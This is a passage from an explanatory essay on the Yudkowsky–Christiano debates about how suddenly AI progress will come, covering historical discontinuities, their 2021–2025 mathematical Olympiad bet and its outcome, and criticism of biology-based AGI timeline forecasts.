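Whether powered flight looks like a sudden jump depends on the measure. The greatest height anyone had reached in a powered aeroplane was zero until 1903, when the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk. The Wright Flyer did not change the cost of carrying a traveller one mile, because nobody could use it to carry passengers anywhere. Aircraft affected that cost only decades later, after a great deal of investment.

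Cotra chose these two measures to explain why Christiano expected smooth progress in some cases and not others. He expected it in cost per mile, because many people were trying to improve that, but not in height flown, because almost nobody was. She thought of the AI equivalent of Kitty Hawk as something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, while Yudkowsky thought of it as AGI itself. "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly," he said.

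Both graphs are accurate, and which is more useful depends on how an AI would come to affect the world. If it has to be sold to millions of customers first, cost and revenue are good measures. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that could act without customers, and for such an AI, when an ability first appears matters more.

The atomic bomb looks sudden on a graph of destruction per bomb. Yudkowsky sarcastically suggested that Christiano could make it look like business as usual by plotting destruction against the whole industry's spending. Christiano thought the bomb was a more extreme case than almost any other technology, but said that the Manhattan Project had taken years and tens of billions of dollars. He thought that even after a few more years and tens of billions more, the improvement in destruction per dollar would have been significant but "not totally insane". Shulman dated the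 big gains in military power per dollar to the hydrogen bomb and the decade that followed.

Christiano also thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was outspending nearly everyone else on weapons. He then corrected himself, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35% of the world's munitions spending and the Manhattan Project for a couple of percent of total munitions spending. The correction helps Yudkowsky a little, since a small part of the spending produced the most dramatic new weapon.

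Yudkowsky gave Bitcoin as an example of a product with no slightly worse predecessor. He asked where to find the cryptocurrency that came out a year earlier, had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas, and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano's only direct answer was that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021. He could have added that Bitcoin's market value, unlike its design, took years to grow from almost nothing, so here too, whether there was a sudden jump depends on what is measured.

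Yudkowsky suggested that the underlying question was whether AGI is more like an innovation or like a performance measure for a whole industry, and Christiano agreed. Christiano thought innovations usually start small and become industries by the time they have large effects, because useful technology generally takes a lot of work. Yudkowsky accepted that it often does, but didn't think that was enough to support Christiano's conclusion. He argued that a key advance might take 20 or 200 people, and that core research teams often work badly above about 50, so a rich industry could still miss it.

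### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts had tried to find out how common sudden jumps are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* used 21 case studies to examine 38 trends, such as the length of the longest bridge and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers extrapolated each trend from its past to estimate how many years it would have taken to reach the new record at the old rate. They called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress and large if it was worth at least 100.

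Whether a jump counts as large depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Suppose a record stands at 100 and a new machine raises it to 2,000. If the record had been rising by 10 units a year, the jump equals 190 years of progress at the earlier rate and counts as large. If it had been rising by 10% a year, it would have reached 2,000 in about 31 years, so the same jump counts as moderate.

The speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic is a real example. AI Impacts (2015) counts the first non-stop flight, made at 106 knots by a converted bomber in 1919, as 351 years of progress at the previous rate. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, was about 35 times as fast as the best aircraft of 1945, but it counts as only about 500 years because speeds had been rising much faster by then.

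Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 had a large one. The researchers found 88 jumps, 39 of them large, from 63 separate events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that ten events caused large jumps that clearly departed from the earlier trend. Another five caused clear jumps worth between ten and a hundred years. Grace counted events because, as AI Impacts explains in a note, people can define as many similar trends as they like. For example, AI Impacts lists Columbus's second voyage as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic and again in the speed of sending a weapon.

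These totals probably overstate the chance that a typical technology will jump, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps instead of sampling at random. In a comment on one of the published logs, the forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated the rate for technologies in general at 24%. Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. People had been working on AI for 60 years, so they had probably found many of the easy improvements. A jump at about human level is also a more specific event than a jump somewhere in the history of AI.

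Some of the jumps also had little practical effect. The Paris Gun, a German siege gun of the First World War, fired shells about 40 kilometres into the air, six times higher than anything people had launched before, but it was not much use as a weapon. This supports Christiano's distinction between measures people can beat with a special effort and the value they actually want. But the study also shows that technologies sometimes advance by more than a century's worth of progress at once, so Yudkowsky was not proposing something unprecedented.

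### Shulman's case for extrapolation

Shulman thought the data supported Christiano. In games and on fixed benchmarks, hardware had improved fairly continuously. Software had improved at a similar overall rate, without ten years of gains arriving in a single year, and progress was smoother on measures that mattered to bigger markets. He explained this with the law of large numbers. When thousands or millions of people contribute ideas of many sizes, the total grows fairly steadily, even if a few of the ideas are large. Shulman allowed that AI is somewhat more likely to pass any given milestone during an unusually fast period, such as the one after researchers began training neural networks on GPUs, but he still thought most milestones would fall outside such periods.

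Yudkowsky complained that people who forecast this way listed cheerful ingredients but not "how many teaspoons of disaster to add". He thought someone reasoning this way in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would build vaccine factories long before regulators approved a vaccine. Shulman replied that historical growth already includes a normal amount of insanity and mistakes, so anyone who extends the trend includes them too. He had lost an even-odds bet on how well the United States would control the pandemic, but had won one that vaccines would arrive with unprecedented speed.

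Extrapolation accounts for familiar kinds of failure, but it can't show that what is being measured will stay the same kind of thing. Yudkowsky imagined Shulman and Christiano at the dawn of humanity, using the variation in how high animals fly to calculate whether a species could ever leave the atmosphere. He said he discussed bridges and bombs only because his opponents seemed to find them relevant.

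### Bensinger's argument from computer science

Bensinger tried to explain exactly why they weren't. He asked the others to suppose that some undiscovered algorithm could reason about science as well as a person, without enormous compute. Whether it exists is a fact about computer science. He saw no reason to expect longer bridges or more sudden changes in ship sizes in a universe where it exists than in one where it doesn't. An efficient market in AI research wouldn't settle the question either, since investors can't price in facts that nobody has discovered.

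In the log of the wider discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Bensinger imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that entirely new physics will one day allow a bomb that can destroy a city. He thought that person shouldn't be confident that the bomb would destroy only cities and not, say, ignite the atmosphere. The history of boats and buildings would be almost no help in judging this, and even rough reasoning about physics would be more useful. He thought the same applied to AGI, where the relevant evidence was how minds work and the fact that one general intelligence, humanity, had already taken over the world. He compared continuing to consult the record of steam engines and telescopes to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

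He objected to calling it absurd that a lone genius might build AGI in a basement, or giving that scenario a probability of about 5%, just because most inventions have little effect at first. He did not claim that the scenario was likely, and he would have accepted a low probability from someone who had studied GPT-3 and concluded that it already thought as humans do on a smaller scale.

Shah defended the 5% as a starting point. If one technology in 20 has had a sudden, enormous effect, someone who knows nothing else should start there and adjust for details. He compared it to guessing whether a stranger has a fake skeleton in her house. Other people's houses don't determine what is in hers, but it's reasonable to say "probably not" until you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. "Totally new physics" would be such a detail for a bomb. Shah saw no such detail for AI because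 he didn't think brains and neural networks were different kinds of thing. On that view, reaching human level is no more special than building the first bridge longer than ten metres.

Ngo found Bensinger persuasive that facts about physics have little to do with facts about intelligence. But he said people can also learn about themselves from history. If great leaps of insight are rare, a route to AGI that doesn't need one is more likely. And if people usually exaggerate how different a new technology will be, they may be doing so with AGI. Bensinger replied that neither lesson would have helped anyone estimate the power of a nuclear bomb.

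Karnofsky made the more practical objection that many startups tell plausible stories about a coming breakthrough that depends on some fact of physics or biology. He didn't see how to give Bensinger's scenario more than a 5% chance without doing the same for all of those stories. Thiel had invested in many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to achieving them.

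Shah eventually agreed that the history of technology would be of little use if AGI really were like the bomb of 1800. That left the two of them disagreeing about AI itself. Bensinger had argued that if there is a year in which AI becomes able to match human scientists, people should judge its impact by what human scientists can do. This is reasonable, but AI that improves smoothly would also reach that level in some particular year, so Christiano's argument about slightly worse AIs still applies.

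### Why nobody could replace Steve Jobs

On 28 September, Yudkowsky offered a different kind of evidence. He said Steve Jobs had been unable to find anyone with even 90% of his taste in design to take over Apple, although he could offer almost unlimited money. A successful founder had told Yudkowsky he would happily pay $100 million for someone who could do 80% of what he did. Yudkowsky had had the same experience. He had spent years writing the essays known as the Sequences, partly because he believed there must be many young people who could become much like him with better guidance. He thought the effort had largely failed.

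Yudkowsky argued that if gradualist reasoning predicts that every leading AI project will have close competitors, it should predict even more confidently that every outstanding person has many near-equals, because billions of humans share almost the same design and there will be far fewer AI projects. Since the prediction about people sounds reasonable but is wrong, he saw little reason to trust the one about AI projects.

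Christiano said he had never made the first prediction. He expected technologies to improve, and people to vary, as each had in the past. He thought batteries, solar panels and AI benchmarks were much better guides to AI than the job market for chief executives. He added that Yudkowsky must be using a similar rule himself, or each year of unremarkable progress would astonish him. Yudkowsky suspected that his opponents were deciding where gradualism applied after seeing where it had worked.

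The evidence about Jobs was also weak. Ngo asked for a source, and Yudkowsky said he was relying on his memory of a conversation with Nick Beckstead. Ngo noted that Apple's share price looked very healthy under Jobs's successor, Tim Cook. One reader of the log pointed out that a second Jobs might exist but be very hard to identify, and would probably prefer to start their own company.

Shulman thought ordinary statistics could explain why such people are rare. If a job requires someone in the top thousandth on each of three unrelated traits, only one person in a billion qualifies, or about eight people alive. Real traits are partly correlated, which raises the number, but each further requirement cuts it again. Large markets also magnify small differences in ability, because the best manager tends to run the biggest company. Karnofsky added that people who enter a field early often keep an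 advantage over more talented people who arrive later.

Shulman's explanation allows for unequal competitors. Data on market shares and the timing of innovations led him to expect leading technology companies to be months to a few years ahead of their followers, often with one clearly dominant firm. He had long argued with Hanson, whose picture of AGI he thought spread abilities and market share too evenly.

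Soares noticed that each side complained that it couldn't use the other's model without making bad predictions. Yudkowsky and Bensinger got bad predictions about Steve Jobs from the gradualist model, and Christiano and Karnofsky got bad predictions about startups from a model with big undiscovered secrets. Soares wanted each side to learn to use the other's model before they went back to looking for a bet.

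## October 2021 to July 2025: the search for a bet, and the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano had wanted a bet since September, because Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprised gradualists. He offered to make a prediction about any quantity or yes/no question Yudkowsky chose. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky spent the end of their 21 September chat looking for a bet and didn't find one. Christiano and Yudkowsky had no bet until February 2022, when Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. It was about a mathematics contest for high-school students, and Christiano thought it had little bearing on most of their debate.

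### The same next few years

Yudkowsky and Christiano forecast the near future in much the same way, by assuming that steady growth would continue. Yudkowsky said that if Christiano predicted three more years of Moore's law, he would do the same, because he knew nothing special about it. On most questions he would defer to *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records at predicting ordinary events. Superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and at the time Yudkowsky hadn't disagreed. He became nervous only as the match approached, and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet. He later counted AlphaGo's win as a failure for the superforecasters, but admitted that he couldn't have said in 2015 that Go would be the trend to break.

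Cotra found this strange. Yudkowsky was confident that powerful AI was coming soon, so she thought he must disagree with superforecasters about something that would happen before 2030. He said he disagreed with them about the "terminal phase". He added that it was daring enough to claim to know anything about the future.

She suggested taking half a dozen benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems, and betting on how many would improve faster than the growth in model size implied. Such a bet suits someone who expects jumps but can't say where. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted they would agree on terms. In the 22–24 September discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he said he generally expects benchmark trends to continue, partly because researchers work to improve the scores. He expected that if he pointed out that AI was taking less and less time to go from human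 to superhuman level, Christiano would extend that trend too.

On 4 November they tried making forecasts for 2024 directly. Christiano's median guess was that machine translation would match a good bilingual speaker typing as fast as possible, and that Google would mostly give it away. Yudkowsky also expected that nobody would make much money from it. Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving by then, and Yudkowsky gave no number.

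Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky couldn't then claim a better track record seems right. But if Yudkowsky would have extended the same trend lines, Christiano's success in extending them is also no evidence about the last few years before AGI.

### Candidates that failed

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most clearly over whether world output would double in four years before AI could end the world. This was also the hardest disagreement to bet on, because Yudkowsky could win only when the end was very near. He asked Christiano for the least impressive thing AI should be unable to do before that doubling, so that they could at least disagree about something earlier. Christiano ruled out only things that would themselves have caused the doubling. He expected his examples to be things like automated factories that build more automated factories within a year, and expected Yudkowsky to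 answer "well duh", which Yudkowsky agreed he would.

In 2022 Christiano tried adding a deadline. He put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, and would have conceded once there no longer seemed to be time for four such years before the end. He found this unsatisfying too, because he still wouldn't have to pay until almost the end.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky had listed events that would make him feel he was living in Christiano's world, which he called the "Paulverse". He would feel this slightly if a company spent more than $50 billion on one model, and much more strongly at $10 trillion. Another sign would be fairly good but ordinary programmers earning $20 million a year. He recognized that this test was one-sided, because Christiano's view didn't require any of these events by a particular date, so their absence couldn't count against it.

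Yudkowsky repeated the list under the 2022 post, with the salary lowered to $10 million, but Christiano didn't expect these things either. He doubted that many programmers would ever earn that much. He thought nobody would spend $10 trillion training one model until humanity had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. He would have preferred to bet on milder versions, such as a $1 billion training run, even though the result would only have "modestly undermined" somebody's worldview.

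A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, looked more promising. Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove it without first making anyone rich, which would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. But Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if AGI was fairly far off, and 40% if it was about five years away, because people might not get round to it. Two days later Christiano said such a proof wouldn't surprise him much, since he expected 7% growth to come late enough to leave plenty of time for one, and they dropped the idea.

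They came closer to a bet when they discussed jumps in efficiency. Christiano said that if DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation quality the next year with a tenth of the training compute, it would count significantly against his view. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which DeepMind released a nearly human-level translator in 2023 and published a graph showing a twelvefold saving. Christiano agreed that such a clean result would surprise him. But Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that a company would publish such a comparison for an expensive model, and without it they would be back to arguing about what had happened.

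### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky thought he had found a case that had already happened. EfficientZero, a new system built on DeepMind's MuZero, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, whereas MuZero had trained on 200 million. In Christiano and colleagues' log of the exchange, Yudkowsky says that this, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of modern AI. He regarded MuZero as the central model for approaching AGI, so he didn't think Christiano could dismiss the result as coming from a neglected area of research.

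The size of the improvement depends on how many frames the older system would have needed to match the newer one, and Gwern estimated about four times as many. The frame counts alone don't give this ratio, because MuZero had ended up playing better. Christiano guessed that earlier algorithms had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so he didn't find another fourfold gain shocking.

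He also asked how hard anyone had been trying. MuZero hadn't been the best system at learning from so few frames even when it came out. A smaller academic group held the record with a program that predicted the game in more detail but didn't use MuZero's method of searching ahead. Combining the two was an obvious step that took a lot of engineering. If DeepMind had already put serious effort into this and failed, Christiano would have given a similar project only a 10–20% chance of making big progress. But Beth Barnes, who was also in the chat, asked a friend at DeepMind, who said the company had tried the main idea before it started focusing on efficiency, then ignored it for a while. DeepMind published similar results within days.

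Karnofsky asked why the conversation hadn't paused when the estimate fell to a fourfold gain. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have. He had first thought the gain was one or two orders of magnitude, and he considered a fourfold gain over two years normal. On 26 November he told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning a small amount of evidence in Christiano's favour.

He added that even if progress is jerky, it has to look smooth almost all the time. In such a world, Christiano would win a little credit most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more "once every year or two". This reasoning is statistically sound, but it means the two views can only be compared over a long list of events chosen beforehand. EfficientZero was a poor choice because Yudkowsky picked it for looking dramatic, and he blamed part of his mistake on that.

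### The terms

By then they had found a real disagreement elsewhere. In November, commenting on one of the published logs, Yudkowsky said he might be more optimistic than Christiano about AI proving theorems. He would not be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023, followed by an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold at about 1% by 2024 and under 4% by the end of 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8% for 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%.

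Olympiad contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve six problems in total. Each problem is worth seven points, and a gold medal usually takes five full solutions. Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, went through the exams from ten recent years and imagined a very impressive theorem-proving program attempting them. He thought gold was unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and imaginable in two. Contestants had won gold with only four solutions more often than he remembered, and an AI would get one attempt a year for several years. He doubled his forecast for gold and kept his forecast for a harder feat at 4%.

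The February 2022 post gives two forecasts, both for an AI built before the contest it enters:

- **Gold:** an AI wins a gold medal at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad, within the contest's time limits. Christiano was below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.
- **Hardest problem:** an AI solves the single hardest problem at one of those Olympiads. Christiano was below 4%, and Yudkowsky gave no figure.

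Problem 6 counted as the hardest problem unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, problem 3 counted instead. Christiano thought machines could already solve most geometry problems, however hard people found them.

### Scoring it in bits

They staked credibility, which Christiano measured in *bits*. Each bit doubles the odds that one forecaster's model is better than the other's. To score an outcome, divide the probabilities the two forecasters gave it and take the logarithm to base 2:

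| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 84% | 92% | 1.095 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

Christiano rounded the second figure to an eighth of a bit. The rewards are so unequal because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, and its absence would therefore have done little to show whose forecast was better.

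A reader might start out thinking that Christiano's model is nine times as likely as Yudkowsky's to be the better one. If an AI won gold, those odds would change from 9:1 to 9:2, and the probability that Yudkowsky's model is better would rise from 10% to 18%. If no AI won gold, that probability would fall to a little over 9%.

Christiano invited Yudkowsky to raise his forecast because he suspected Yudkowsky would want to claim more than one bit if he won. When Yudkowsky didn't, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%. He had also written that readers who gave the two men equal weight should now give the winner more, in these proportions. After a commenter called this far too strong, he softened it and moved it to a footnote. Both men had thought about the question for only a few hours, and Christiano agreed it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

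### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano also wrote down in advance how an AI gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, and the second multiplies them by 2.3, so each is an update of at least one bit.

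He gave that takeoff figure because he thought an AI winning gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on slow, steady scaling. It would also be some evidence that he was generally too confident about what AI couldn't do.

He then listed what the result wouldn't show. It would be weak evidence about the deep nature of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. It wouldn't test trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It also wouldn't test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving, or whether investors put a lot of money into important uses of AI before AGI, because theorem proving mattered little to the economy. He put the chance of a silver or bronze medal at maybe 20%, and wouldn't count that outcome for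 either side.

These exclusions make the hard-takeoff update difficult to justify. Christiano expected AGI to come from a crowded, well-funded field, but he said the Olympiad would provide little evidence about such fields. A 20-point rise makes sense mainly if he was admitting that his whole picture of AI progress might be wrong.

### July 2025

In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved four of the six Olympiad problems, a silver-medal result. Some traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, then argued that a newer model could settle the bet by winning gold on the 2024 problems. Christiano said he would judge the bet only by the 2025 contest.

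Shortly before it, he posted detailed conditions, which appear in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. It had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and submit one proof per problem, with no partial credit. A company couldn't run a hundred attempts and report the best, or adjust the system after seeing the questions. Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. The market's probability of gold was 45%.

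That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems. In its announcement, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI gave the model's score as 35 out of 42, just enough for gold. A later comment under Christiano's post reports that the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

Neither model solved problem 6. It was a combinatorics problem, which made it the year's hardest under Christiano's rule. He therefore lost the bet but was right in his more confident forecast, that an AI would not solve the hardest problem. He had mainly worried that a conventional theorem prover would win gold by solving the more mechanical problems in a year with a low cut-off. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, unusual combinatorics, but both models won gold without it.

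### How much the medals revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes this to bad luck with the problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems in steps of five. He rated the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25, and gave problem 6 a 50, which Epoch AI calls "brutal". Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50.

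AI had already solved problems rated above 25. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before, and in May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved one rated 30 from the US national contest. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved problem 3 when given four tries and came close on two others. So the medals placed AI somewhere between medium and brutal, the same range as before. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the new models wrote five proofs without logical gaps and had only one submission.

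Yudkowsky's win is still meaningful. Epoch AI was comparing July 2025 with the previous few months, while the bet compared it with what the two bettors had expected in 2021. Relative to those expectations, the big surprise came gradually, over the years in which models learned to solve such problems at all.

### One bet between two worldviews

The one bet they agreed on was unlikely to do much to distinguish between the two views. If Yudkowsky's probabilities were right, he could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If Christiano's were right, Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04. They would have needed about a hundred independent bets like this one to reach odds of around 30 to 1. That many bets would also have given Yudkowsky a fair chance of getting some of his occasional large wins.

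Both debaters thought AI would probably fail, though Yudkowsky gave it a higher chance of success. Beating Christiano's forecast did not require Yudkowsky's theory. One commenter on the bet gave gold a 30% chance, on the intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. By the same scoring, that commenter beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits, nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%.

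The bet also depended only on whether AI would reach a certain level by a certain date. Yudkowsky would win whether progress was steep but smooth or came in a sudden jump, and the improvement from silver in 2024 to gold in 2025 looks more like smooth progress. The result is therefore better evidence for shorter timelines than for a hard takeoff, and it supports Christiano's planned update about 2040 more than his other one.

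## December 2021: the charge that forecasts from biology have always failed

The Olympiad bet concerned a date less than four years away. Open Philanthropy's biological anchors report gave a median date about thirty years away, and Yudkowsky thought nobody could forecast AGI that far ahead. He thought people could tell that AGI would come eventually, because researchers keep making progress and the human brain proves that the problem has a solution, but that they almost never get the timing of a new technology right until about two years beforehand, and often not even then.

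Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published on 1 December 2021, that the report repeated an old trick of taking some quantity from biology, working out when computers will match it, and treating that as the date of AGI. He called this "the trick that never works" in his subtitle.

The essay is an imagined dialogue set between 1988 and 2020, and Yudkowsky wrote nearly all of it. A character called Eliezer argues with a series of forecasters, the last of whom is called OpenPhil. Eliezer reasons as Yudkowsky did in 2021, but in the early scenes he doesn't know about later events. Another character, Humbali, keeps asking him "what if you're wrong?", and Yudkowsky says at the end that Open Philanthropy doesn't argue like Humbali.

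The dialogue form makes it hard to tell how well the real opponents could have answered. When OpenPhil says that its model fits the past very well, Eliezer asks how. Yudkowsky replaces the answer with a note saying that he can't predict what they would say, then has Eliezer reject the unwritten answer. Karnofsky objected that the OpenPhil character scorns Moravec's forecast as obviously too early, which neither he nor Cotra believed.

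### From one brain to all of evolution

These are the main forecasts as *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* presents them:

| Year | Forecaster | Quantity from biology | Figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Computation to run one brain | 10¹³ operations per second | AGI in about 2010 |
| 2001 | Ray Kurzweil | Computation to run one brain | 2×10¹⁶ operations per second | A $1,000 computer that powerful in 2023 |
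| About 2006 | Somebody on the internet | Computation in all brains before modern humans | 10⁴³ operations in total | No AGI any time soon |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Computation to train a brain-sized network | 3×10¹⁴ parameters, 10¹³ training updates | Median of 2050 |

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina because researchers understood it better than the rest of the brain. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he compared the retina's detection of edges and motion with computer vision programs that did similar work, and concluded that a computer would need a billion operations per second to match it. He then multiplied by ten thousand to cover the brain's other neurons.

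Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated the brain's computation to be 2,000 times higher. Yudkowsky objected instead to Kurzweil's expectation that computers would keep getting cheaper on the same curve for decades after they matched the brain. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why AIs that think thousands of times faster than people wouldn't speed up the curve. Kurzweil replied that their research was what would keep it on track.

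The unnamed forecaster thought Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a brain but left out the computation needed to invent one. Moravec's computer, at 10¹³ operations per second, would need about 3×10²² years to perform 10⁴³ operations, roughly two trillion times the age of the universe. Yudkowsky admitted he had forgotten the exact number of operations and remembered only that it was ten to the forty-something.

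By 2020, developers trained neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a network in directions that reduce its errors. This takes far less computation than evolution's blind search, so Open Philanthropy based its main estimates on the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. According to Yudkowsky, each forecaster had replaced the previous forecaster's flawed number with a better one, but kept the assumption that AI would use computation in much the way biology had. He thought this assumption made every such number irrelevant.

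The 2020 report doesn't fit neatly at the end of this sequence, because Cotra still gave the earlier quantities some weight through her lifetime and evolution anchors.

Yudkowsky also warned against thinking that Moravec had missed something obvious. In 1988, chess programs searched through possible moves without an enormous training phase first. Even in 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 models. Nobody then had a standard way to improve a single model by giving it much more computation. The correction that looked obvious in 2020 depended on a technique that hardly worked when Moravec was writing, and Yudkowsky expected later techniques to make the 2020 report look just as dated.

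He included one of his own failed forecasts after a colleague who read a draft suggested it. In 1999, aged nineteen, he had written that the most realistic date for AI to transcend humanity was 2020, with a war fought using nanotechnology before 2015.

### What Moravec predicted

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had got Moravec wrong. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec says that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have the power of a brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Christiano took this to mean that AI would have transformative effects between those dates, with wide error bars.

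In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) gave a later date than the essay does. He expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by about 2028. Kokotajlo looked through the book after reading the exchange and also found a prediction that, within half a century, robots working alongside people would reason far better than humans and move and perceive about as well.

Moravec expected the first sufficiently powerful supercomputer around 2010, which was slightly too cautious. Yudkowsky dates the first one to 2008, but Moravec describes one that Virginia Tech built in 2004 from 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. Moravec adds that such machines weren't available for robotics. AI researchers had worked for decades on computers that managed about a million operations per second, while the most powerful machines went to other users. The price of computing therefore mattered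 to his forecast as much as its peak speed. The writer Gwern made a similar point in the comments, that cheap hardware lets the research begin and the research then takes time.

Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated his argument by 1998, after ten more years had made the earlier date look less likely. Such an update can't explain the forty-year figure, which was already in the 1988 book.

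He was right that Moravec based his AI timeline on hardware progress. Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers get better computers. He also wrote that year, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

Moravec's predicted dates also kept getting later. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was saying about twenty years, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. Neither effort happened, so those forecasts never got a proper test. But *Mind Children* then predicted forty years, his 1995 article *Robots Inherit Human Minds* predicted that robots would surpass people in about fifty years, and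 in 1999 *Rise of the Robots* predicted that they would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Meanwhile, his estimate of the brain's computation had grown from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second. He made the last increase by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

### Platt's law

Yudkowsky called this kind of pattern *Platt's law*, which says that people always forecast that AI will arrive thirty years from when they speak. Charles Platt wrote *The Silicon Man* and, according to Elon University's collection of predictions, interviewed Moravec for *Wired* in 1995. Yudkowsky had the Eliezer character ask OpenPhil, before hearing any details, whether its report happened to put AGI about thirty years away. When OpenPhil explained that its model also included a rate of algorithmic progress, Eliezer said he had been wondering which adjustable parameter had let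 it hit thirty years so exactly.

Kokotajlo thought it mattered a lot whether Platt's law was true. If forecasters nearly always say AI is thirty years away, that is some evidence that they are choosing parameters to get an answer that sounds reasonable. He posted a graph of past predictions that AI Impacts had collected. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, drew the law's prediction as a line on the graph and judged the law "pretty much empirically validated", by the standards of a half-joking law. Charlie Steiner thought the data was only semi-decent even after 1994, but saw a median of about 35 years from then on.

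Karnofsky disagreed. He thought a line fitted to the predictions would lie some way from Platt's and would imply that a report written in 2020 should give a date more than thirty years away. Barnett then fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the total squared error, and the result supported Karnofsky. But a few very distant forecasts can shift such a line considerably, so Barnett repeated the fit without any forecast later than 2100, a cut-off he called arbitrary. The new line was much closer to Platt's, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

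The second regression only weakly supports the law because it leaves out the forecasts that most clearly break it. The cut-off also becomes stricter over time, falling from 140 years ahead for a forecast made in 1960 to 80 years ahead for one made in 2020. A looser pattern remains, which is that people who forecast AGI often say it is a few decades away.

Readers could also use the anchors report and arrive at estimates other than thirty years. Karnofsky's median for transformative AI was about 2060, forty years after the report, and he knew several people who had used the same analysis and expected transformative AI within fifteen years. By 2022, as Astral Codex Ten notes, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In two years, her expected wait had fallen from about thirty years to eighteen, whereas under Platt's law it would have stayed the same.

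A forecast can fit the law perfectly and still be true. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who said "thirty years" in 2000 will have been right. Yudkowsky seemed to accept this in the case of the writer Vernor Vinge, who cited Platt in a 1993 speech that also predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Yudkowsky guessed that the thirty-year figure was a joke at Vinge's own expense. He thought the serious prediction was Vinge's remark that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2021 Yudkowsky considered that prediction still open.

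Adam Shimi, who had written about Yudkowsky's way of reasoning, told Kokotajlo that the law was probably the least important thing in the essay. He said that none of the essay's arguments would change if no one had ever forecast AGI thirty years ahead.

### Moravec and the alternatives

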